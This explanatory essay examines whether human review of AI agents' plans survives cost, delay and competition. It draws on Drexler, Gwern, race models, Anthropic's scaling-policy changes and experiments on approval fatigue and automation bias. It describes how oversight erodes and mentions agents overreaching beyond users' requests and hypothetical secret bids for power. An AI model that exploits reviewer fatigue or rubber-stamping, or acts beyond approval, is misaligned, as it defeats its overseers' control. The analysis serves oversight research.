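# Does review of AI plans survive time pressure, cost and competition?

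## What is plan review, and what does it cost in time and labour?

Plan review means examining a proposed course of action and deciding whether it may go ahead. The practice is much older than computers. A city engineer checks drawings before a builder digs, and a hospital committee reads a trial protocol before doctors enrol patients. Plan review now matters for artificial intelligence because of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and can write out a plan before they act. A person can read that plan and reject it. But people read plans more slowly than agents write them, and a firm that waits for its reviewers may fall behind one that doesn't.

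### Drexler's open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues for building review into the structure of AI systems. He objects to what he calls the unitary agent, a single system that holds the goals, makes the plan and acts on it. Its plans stay inside it and may be unreadable and "in effect secret", and people may get only one chance to set its goals.

An open agency divides that work among separate systems and people. Suppose a company wants a new factory, one of Drexler's examples of a suitable task. Its managers write the goal and the budget into a prompt. From that prompt, generative models draft a variety of proposals, most of which nobody will use. Other models, working independently of the drafters, compare the proposals and look for faults. Drexler writes only that these critics "help select" proposals, but he intends open agencies for work that combines human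 guidance with delegation, so the managers would naturally make the choice. Task agents then carry out the chosen plan a little at a time, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors check the results and guide revisions.

Drexler expects safety from this arrangement even if no single component deserves much trust. When one system writes a plan for another to carry out, the second system must be able to interpret it, so people can usually read it too (he adds "with caveats"). He treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. Limits on time and money leave a task agent less room for the open-ended goals that might motivate a secret bid for power. People also continue to direct many systems over time, so a mistake in one need not be final. He claims only that separation makes imperfect alignment techniques (methods for getting AI to do what people intend) more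 effective and their failures less catastrophic.

Readable plans protect people only if someone reads them and is able and willing to refuse them. The open agency model leaves a large gap here because it does not require a human reviewer. Drexler says explicitly that it describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that very capable AI models could in principle fill every role.

One commenter on the post doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough to compete for much economic work. Another replied that models could do the evaluating in real time, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the computing cost, and that companies held responsible for harm would pay for it. The first commenter had pictured people answering a query at every decision, and withdrew that part of the objection. The 10-to-20 figure is a guess, but the exchange identifies the main factor in how slow an open agency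 is, which is whether people or models do the reviewing.

The agents that people review in 2026 are only partly open in Drexler's sense. Typically one language model writes the plan, a person reviews it, and the same model carries it out. Drexler called such agents "opaque, unitary" and doubted that they were the best place to start.

### Before or after, in the loop or on it

Prior approval requires someone to decide on a plan before it goes ahead, while an audit checks plans or actions after the system has carried them out. An audit can find a bad pattern and stop it from recurring, but it can't reverse a payment. Even a request for approval can arrive too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that does something irreversible before asking is only giving notice, and the person no longer has any control over that action.

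With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person falls asleep, an in-the-loop system stops working, but an on-the-loop system carries on unsupervised. The term "on the loop" is common in military writing, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists boredom among the dangers for such supervisors, along with systems too fast for anyone to challenge.

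The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only at critical points, such as before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the loosest, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

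### Approving the plan or approving each step

A reviewer can approve a whole plan once or approve individual actions as they come up. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls these plan preview, which shows the intended workflow before anything consequential happens, and step confirmation, which asks for approval before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. The two methods catch different mistakes. For example, someone who only approves the plan "book the cheapest suitable flight" can't notice that the agent later typed the wrong date.

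An experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) shows the difference between reviewing a plan and overseeing its execution. In it, 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking travel and paying a credit card. Depending on their group, participants could edit the assistant's plan, intervene while it carried the plan out, do both, or do neither. In one task, the plan combined two actions in a single step, and the assistant then missed a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, even if they could intervene during execution, while 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did. In another task, the plan was fine but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the assistant ran by itself, 3 to 6 percent of participants succeeded, compared with 22 or 23 percent when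 they could intervene.

Those numbers are low even for the better groups, and the study's other results are not encouraging for plan review by ordinary users. Three of the six plans had flaws. Of the participants who saw a flawed plan but couldn't change it, only 3 to 21 percent, depending on the task and group, declined to trust it. Editing a perfect plan lowered its average score from 5 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Involvement at both stages also raised participants' mental load. The participants were online workers earning a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, so professionals reviewing work they must answer for may well do better.

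Professionals seem to treat approving a plan differently from approving a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. These rates don't measure how many errors each kind of review catches, because most single actions are routine and a programmer may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the single-action requests with its own software. Still, people seem more likely to have an opinion about a plan than about the hundredth request to run a command.

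The weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them colleagues at Microsoft, and found that several judged finished work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious burden of review is the time spent reading. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read their own code much faster than an agent's, and one spent a long time understanding a program just to change something like a font size. Revisions add to the reading because the agent may alter parts that were already fine, so the reviewer feels obliged to read everything again.

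Review also adds waiting time, since a plan that needs ten minutes of attention can sit in somebody's queue for a day. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026), by Avery Pennarun, a programmer and chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, offers the rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes 5 hours with a colleague's review, about a week with prior approval of a design document, and a fiscal quarter if another team has to schedule the work. These figures are for elapsed time, nearly all of it spent waiting. The rule is not a measurement. Pennarun says someone showed it to him decades ago and he knows of no theoretical basis for it. His later examples also include delays from things other than review, such as finding a slot on another team's calendar.

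The rule is useful mainly for showing how little time faster drafting saves when review is slow. If an AI writes the bug fix in 3 minutes instead of 30 but the review still takes 5 hours, the total time falls by less than a tenth. Waiting for review delays less work when the agent can do something unrelated in the meantime, and more when its next job depends on the answer.

Delay can also lose an opportunity, and this cost varies far more than the others. An order for office chairs can wait a few days, but a response to a break-in on a computer network may be worthless after a minute, even if the review took little labour.

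The last cost is expertise. A reviewer has to know enough to judge the plan, and people who do are scarce and usually have other work. IMDA warns that people who aren't software engineers may be unable to tell whether software an agent writes for them is sound. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise automated work gradually lose the skills that supervision requires, and they recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided. This practice takes paid time that isn't included in the minutes spent reviewing each plan.

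### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI agent drafts a 20-step plan in 2 minutes, and a competent person needs 15 minutes to read it, or 45 seconds a step. If both work through an eight-hour day without a break, the agent writes 240 plans and the reviewer reads 32. Reading the remaining 208 would take another 52 hours.

There are a few ways to close the gap:

| Response | What it takes |
|---|---|
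| Hire more reviewers | 7.5 reviewers for each agent, with no breaks |
| Read faster | 2 minutes a plan, or 6 seconds a step |
| Read only some plans | 13 percent of them read, 87 percent unread |
| Slow the agent down | 4 plans an hour, one every 15 minutes |

If an agent drafts a plan in 1 minute instead of 2, it takes twice as many reviewers to keep up, because each review still takes as long as before. These calculations are based on two unlikely assumptions, that the agent never stops drafting and that every plan is worth carrying out. Agents also spend time carrying out plans, and a company that wants only 5 plans a day can review them without difficulty. Finding out whether such queues form in real workplaces requires measurement.

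Approving a plan step by step adds waiting time, even when the total reading time is the same. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action at each request, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes. If each request waits 5 minutes for an answer, approving a 20-step plan once adds 5 minutes, while approving each step separately adds 100.

### How review erodes without anyone abolishing it

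A company under this kind of pressure can cut back plan review in at least five ways without announcing it or removing the approval step.

- Reviewers pay less attention. The reviewer who moves from 15 minutes a plan to 2 still leaves a complete record of approvals. When this comes from answering one request after another, the usual name for it is approval fatigue.
- Review covers fewer plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a submission to a US government consultation, argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. IMDA, for its part, calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.
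- Software takes over the approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated approver, a program that decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead, the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans.
- The proposer and the approver merge. One model may check its own plan, or the person who approves the work may be the person who wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should also be its overseer, yet most users of agents are in exactly that position.
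- People give approval in bulk. A user who clicks "don't ask again" has approved every later action of that kind, unseen. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either done this for commands to the operating system or switched the requests off altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about agents' handling of files, automatic approval played a part in 80.

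Some of these changes may be sensible. Software might judge better than a tired person, and a plan to rename a folder hardly needs an expert. But a manager will find it hard to tell from the approval log whether a change was sensible or neglectful. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's proposals and how quickly they answer, since few rejections and fast answers may point to rubber-stamping. They may also mean that the plans were good. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking more directly by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches.

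## Why would a competitor drop review that prevents harm?

A company can know that review prevents harm and still drop the review if it expects to gain less from avoiding that harm than it spends in time and money.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a company is deciding whether a person should review each plan that its AI agent drafts. Let p be the chance that a plan is harmful, d the share of harmful plans that the reviewer catches, and L the loss that the company itself bears when a harmful plan goes ahead. On average, review then saves p × d × L per plan. It costs the reviewer's labour, c, plus the delay, which is the number of hours t multiplied by the value v of an hour. Review pays for the company when

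p × d × L > c + v × t

If a plan has a 1 percent chance of costing the company $100,000 and a reviewer catches 60 percent of harmful plans, each review saves $600 on average. If the review takes $60 of labour and delays the plan by 4 hours, whether it pays for itself depends on the cost of each hour of delay. At $50 an hour, review costs $260, for an average net saving of $340. At $200 an hour, it costs $860, and the company loses an average of $260 on every plan it reviews. The break-even point is $135 an hour.

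The two cases have the same plans and reviewer but differ in the value of an hour, which rivals can change. If every other supplier takes a day to reply, a customer who has to wait 4 hours has nowhere faster to go. But once a rival replies in ten minutes, a supplier that takes 4 hours may lose the order.

The company's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a harmful plan costs society $500,000, of which the company bears $100,000, each review prevents $3,000 of harm on average, and $2,400 of that would have fallen on others. Review is therefore worth having even at $860. Its cost to society is probably lower than that, because an order the company loses to a faster rival is a gain for the rival.

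A manager would struggle to apply the rule from experience, because labour and delay are visible every week while p and d are mostly guesses. If a firm handles 5 plans a month, each with a 1 percent chance of harm, it could drop review and still have a better than even chance of seeing no harm for a year. The rule also ignores good plans that a reviewer wrongly rejects, which would count against review.

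### Two firms that would both rather keep review

Suppose two similar firms compete in the same market, and each earns $2,000 per plan before the costs of harm and review. Harm costs a firm an average of $1,000 per plan without review and $400 with it. Review costs $60 in labour and takes 4 hours, and each hour of delay costs the firm $50 whatever its rival does. If only one firm reviews, it loses another $150 of business to its rival for each hour of delay.

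| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | Each earns $1,340 | Firm earns $740, rival $1,600 |
| **Firm drops review** | Firm earns $1,600, rival $740 | Each earns $1,000 |

Whether or not the rival keeps review, the firm earns $260 more by dropping it. So both firms drop it and earn $1,000 each, although each would earn $1,340 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has misjudged the risk, and both would gain from a binding agreement to keep review. Calls for a coordinated slowdown in AI development rest on the same reasoning.

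Whether firms keep review depends heavily on how much business moves to the faster firm. If the faster firm took less than $85 of business per hour of delay, both firms would keep review without any agreement. In the late 2000s, stockbroking was closer to the case where firms drop review, and some US brokers let fast-trading clients send orders to exchanges without pre-trade checks.

### When the game doesn't apply

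The dilemma goes away if buyers can see the quality of a firm's review and will pay for it. In the example, a premium of more than $260 per plan is enough. But buyers notice speed immediately and can hardly judge the quality of review, since even a hurried reviewer leaves a complete log of approvals.

The incentive to drop review also goes away if the firm bears enough of the losses it causes. If it bears the full $500,000, review saves it $3,000 per plan and costs $860. A company whose agent runs its own warehouse bears most of the loss from a bad plan, but one whose agent writes software for thousands of strangers bears much less of it. Making firms pay for harm helps only up to a point, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank would lose the same amount whether the harm was $500,000 or $5 million.

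Finally, customers may discover errors before they buy again. A customer whose parcels go to the wrong city this week won't order again next week, so the firm loses future business on top of what the mistake cost it. With review at $200 an hour, about $43,000 of lost future business per harmful plan would justify it. A security hole in software, though, may stay hidden for years while the careless firm wins customers.

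### The argument that competition removes the person

The best-known argument that human review will disappear is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern. A tool AI only gives answers or recommendations, and people decide what to do with them, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern was responding to a proposal to make advanced AI safe by building only tools and having a human approve and carry out every action. He thinks this arrangement is unstable because users of agents will outcompete users of tools.

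Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The time one step takes limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. He imagines a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

By the same arithmetic, removing the reviewer speeds up the process by a larger factor as the AI gets faster. Suppose review takes 4 hours and the agent's work also takes 4 hours. Removing the reviewer makes the process twice as fast. If the agent's work takes 1 hour, removing the reviewer makes the process 5 times as fast, and if it takes 6 minutes, 41 times. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects but better on speed or cost.

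Gwern also argues that human supervisors eventually stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among several programs' suggestions. By around 2007, he writes, human mistakes were deciding games, even slips of the mouse, and the human contribution has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings. He expects the contribution of other supervisors to shrink too, as they lose their skills and eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

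The chess example is less relevant to plan review than it looks. Players handed over the moves because human involvement made their results worse. In the break-even rule, this is a fall in d, the share of harmful plans that the reviewer catches, and if d falls to zero, dropping review loses no benefit. The two-firm game is more worrying because both firms drop review even though the reviewer still catches 60 percent of harmful plans. Chess also has a clear winner, and a bad move hurts the player within minutes. Gwern's point that human error causes most airline accidents has a different weakness, since accident statistics don't count the crashes that pilots prevented.

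Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run learns more efficiently. This matters less for plan review, because an agent that needs approval before it spends money or deletes files can still decide for itself what to read and how long to think. Review slows the agent somewhat and takes away some of its freedom to experiment in the outside world, but it leaves most of the advantages that Gwern lists.

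He allows that law, unusual circumstances, and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but he claims that the pressure will always be there. This is plausible, but to apply the break-even rule we need to know how strong the pressure is in a particular market, which his claim doesn't establish.

### A race in which safety slows everyone down

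*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

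A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Cutting stops being worthwhile when the gain and the cost are equal:

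s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s, and the formula gives these values:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 20% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Disaster is less likely when skill matters more (a larger μ), because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others, until no team gains from cutting further.

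Their most surprising result is that knowing more about teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ = 2 and enmity 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team knows everyone's. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners. Publishing every team's progress might therefore make a close race more dangerous, although it would also help teams check whether others were keeping an agreement.

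The race model is relevant to plan review because approval is one of the precautions a team can cut. The model also weakens the idea that firms will keep review if they bear their own losses. In the model, the winning team bears the full harm of any disaster it causes, yet it may still cut safety because it badly wants to win.

But the model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it describes an extreme contest with one prize and one winner. Most companies that use AI agents compete for many small contracts, can recover from losing one, and meet the same rivals again. The model fits the companies developing the most advanced AI better than it fits travel agencies. Even for those AI companies, the model doesn't imply that safety always gives way, as the zeros in the table show.

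### Drexler's answer, and his exception

Drexler gives a reason to expect that companies will keep separate approval without being forced to. Large tasks such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug already require coordinating many skills and technologies over time. Organizations divide exploratory planning, strategic decisions, project management, the work itself, reporting and auditing among different people. Drexler argues that merging these into one opaque process would be costly, and that any gain in simplicity would be "illusory".

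Amdahl's law supports him here. If a factory takes two years to build and the review of its plan takes a week, a rival that skips the review saves only about 1 percent of the time. A mistake in the plan could delay the factory by far more than a week.

Drexler makes an exception for narrow tasks such as playing board games and driving cars, which individual people perform with "fast decision cycles". He accepts that a single agent may do such work efficiently and without problems. This exception covers many of Gwern's examples. Decisions in trading and chess take minutes or much less, and a drone operator may have little longer. The two writers disagree more about which kind of task will matter most than about any given task.

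Drexler says that merging roles would be expensive but gives no figures. Human organizations separate roles partly because no one person has the time or skills to do everything, and this reason may not apply to an AI model that can fill every role. Someone would still need to be accountable, but that is a weaker reason to keep roles separate when the firm doesn't pay for the harm.

His argument is also a stronger case for dividing the work than for keeping the evaluator's right to refuse. A company could keep separate systems for planning and execution because that is convenient, but reduce the evaluator between them to a formality. A large task such as a factory project also includes thousands of purchase orders and schedule changes, and managers might review the overall plan carefully while software approves everything below it. One commenter on Drexler's post gave the extreme example of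 using nanotechnology to reverse ageing, where there would never be enough people to oversee every tiny machine.

Some tasks that are slow now will also become fast. If AI agents cut a year of design work to a day, a week of review goes from a small part of the schedule to most of it, and Gwern's argument starts to apply to work that had seemed slow enough to be safe from it. Building and clinical trials will speed up less, because concrete has to set and patients have to be followed over time. Review should therefore last longest on tasks where something physical is slower than the reviewer. It is most likely to be dropped on tasks done entirely on a computer, such as software development.

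### A pledge to pause, and what happened to it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently loosened a check on itself because of its rivals. In September 2023 it had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. The "plan" under review was a decision to train or release a more capable model. If a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further.

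The original text of Anthropic's safety promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. The May 2025 version was more specific. If a model in training became at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

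On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It called this a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*).

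The old pledge had a condition that many press reports left out. A footnote in the May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this an "escape clause" and note that the 2023 version had a much narrower one, for an extreme emergency. They write that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct that impression.

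Anthropic's new policy still commits it to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported only part of the rule, that pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it had no lead over competitors.

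Both conditions fit the two-firm game. A company with a clear lead loses little from an hour's delay, and a company whose rivals all take precautions can take them too without falling behind. But knowing which situation applies is difficult. Anthropic requires clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

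In the same week, the US defence secretary threatened to end Anthropic's government contract unless it allowed unrestricted military use of its models. That dispute was about limits on customers' use of Claude, and the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the policy.

The case is weaker evidence for a race to the bottom than the headlines suggested. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for competition that it expected. It also kept its existing safeguards, which it had found it could afford, and gave up a promise about future ones that might be far more expensive. This is roughly what the break-even rule predicts. But a company that simply wanted to sell more would offer the same justification, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

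Anthropic also added some review. It now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the chief executive, the board and an independent trust must all approve the report. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, particularly because they think these reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the pledge to pause troubled them less than it might have, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

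Nine months later, on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presented Anthropic's voluntary steps alongside principles that he wants legislators to adopt for the whole industry. A developer in a close race can evidently still choose to wait, though pausing general release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing training, because the company can go on improving its models and using them internally.

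## How do time pressure and repeated approvals affect a reviewer's judgment?

The break-even example assumed a reviewer who catches 60 percent of harmful plans. People who approve an AI agent's actions sometimes do about that well. But in one large experiment they caught 13.6 percent, and those who had already answered dozens of approval requests caught an even smaller share.

### One dangerous command per session

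Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026, alongside its decision to make an automated approver the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. The agent asked permission for one command after another, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

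Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated approver blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

At these rates, review would not be worth its cost in the break-even example. With a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of harmful plans saves the company $136 a plan on average. One who catches 5 percent saves $50, which is less than the $60 of labour, so the company would lose money on review even if it caused no delay.

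The sample is large enough that chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. It is less clear how far the result applies to real work, because the testers weren't working on their own code. They would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and a tester who assumed that the test environment was harmless would have been right. Anthropic also sells the alternative that the experiment favours.

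The drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the swap, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest anyway. With one planted command per tester, the test also can't show whether people become more careful after a scare. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and led to more checking, but the interviews didn't establish how long such caution lasts.

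A smaller experiment gave a much better result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action themselves stopped about 60 percent of the overreach.

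Yan's participants had far fewer requests, and a much larger share of them were bad. The requests also described actions that are easy to picture, such as spending money or sending a message. Any of these differences might explain the higher rate. Even so, people answering only 18 requests let through about 40 percent of the actions they hadn't asked for. Some may have approved an extra action because they liked the idea, not because they were inattentive.

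### Do people read plans more carefully than single steps?

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its single actions, and Anthropic suggests that many approve single actions by reflex. The 97 percent approval rate can't show that by itself. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of them, and so does a lazy reviewer who approves the dangerous command and refuses a harmless one. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to plant a command already known to be dangerous among those they review.

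There are still good reasons to expect reviewers to think more about a plan than about a request to approve a single step. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user still has a view about the direction of the work, whereas a single-step request is often one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared the ways agents ask for approval. It found that plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, and that requests to approve single commands, which dominate commercial products, give the least.

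Some approval requests don't contain the information a reviewer needs, however closely they read them. Of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved uninformative requests. One example in the paper is a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

Reviewing plans instead of individual commands also leaves more time for each decision. A reviewer with ten minutes can give 6 seconds to each of 100 commands or 2 minutes to each of 5 plans.

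The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is still weak evidence that plan review catches more harm, because users may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety. A fair comparison would plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands. In the nearest existing test, by He and colleagues, only 3 to 21 percent of people shown a flawed plan that they couldn't edit declined to trust it. Anthropic's 13.6 percent falls inside that range. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because He and colleagues tested online workers on ordinary mistakes, but they give no sign that people are good at spotting trouble when it appears in a plan.

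Experienced users seem to want neither kind of approval request for most of their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have chosen to put their attention into supervising rather than approving. They may still interrupt too late, since interrupting can't undo a deletion.

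### Why reviewers miss things

Approval fatigue is only one reason reviewers miss things. Several others can affect even an alert reviewer, and they call for different remedies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests instead of looking for evidence. A person may adopt a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In plan review, the plan is itself the suggestion, and a reviewer who assumes it is probably fine will look for reasons to agree. Reviewers don't have to be tired for this to happen, so it can affect even the first request. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies in which faulty decision-support software made clinicians 26 percent more likely to make a wrong judgment.

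A person who watches for something hour after hour, or who sees the same kind of warning again and again, gradually pays less attention to it. The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern. But people also stop checking after a run of successes because they conclude that it isn't worth the effort. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed examined an AI's work at first, then decided to "offload this" once satisfied that the AI was doing a good job. Rest would help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't reverse a decision like this.

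Bad requests are also easier to miss when they are rare. In studies of visual search, the kind of task that airport baggage screeners do, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Someone who almost never finds anything comes to expect nothing and stops searching sooner. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a careful look takes 30 seconds, a reviewer has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one. Few people would stay that careful unprompted. Rarity may also partly explain why Yan's participants, for whom 7 requests in 18 were bad, did so much better than Anthropic's. A more reliable agent makes fewer bad proposals, so its reviewer has less reason to look for the remaining ones.

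Loss of skill is slower than any of these and harder to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A programmer who no longer writes code eventually finds it harder to judge code, and one of Dissanayake's interviewees described their coding skills as "getting rusty". Experiments that last an afternoon can't measure this loss, and most of the evidence for it in people who supervise AI agents is self-reported.

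Reviewers may not notice these effects. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes because they ran only general checks and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect. A company will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they are checking carefully.

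### Judging AI advice against the clock

Reviewers who are short of time follow bad advice more often. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 online participants 20 minutes of logic puzzles, in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens according to a set of rules. Half of them saw two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which was not enforced.

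Some participants got no advice, some saw an AI's recommendation before answering, and some saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. The best medicine scored 1 and a second-best one 0.5. "Bad advice" in the last column of the table means a wrong or second-best recommendation.

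| | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No advice | 86 | 0.66 | n/a |
| Advice before answering | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No advice | 44 | 0.51 | n/a |
| Advice before answering | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

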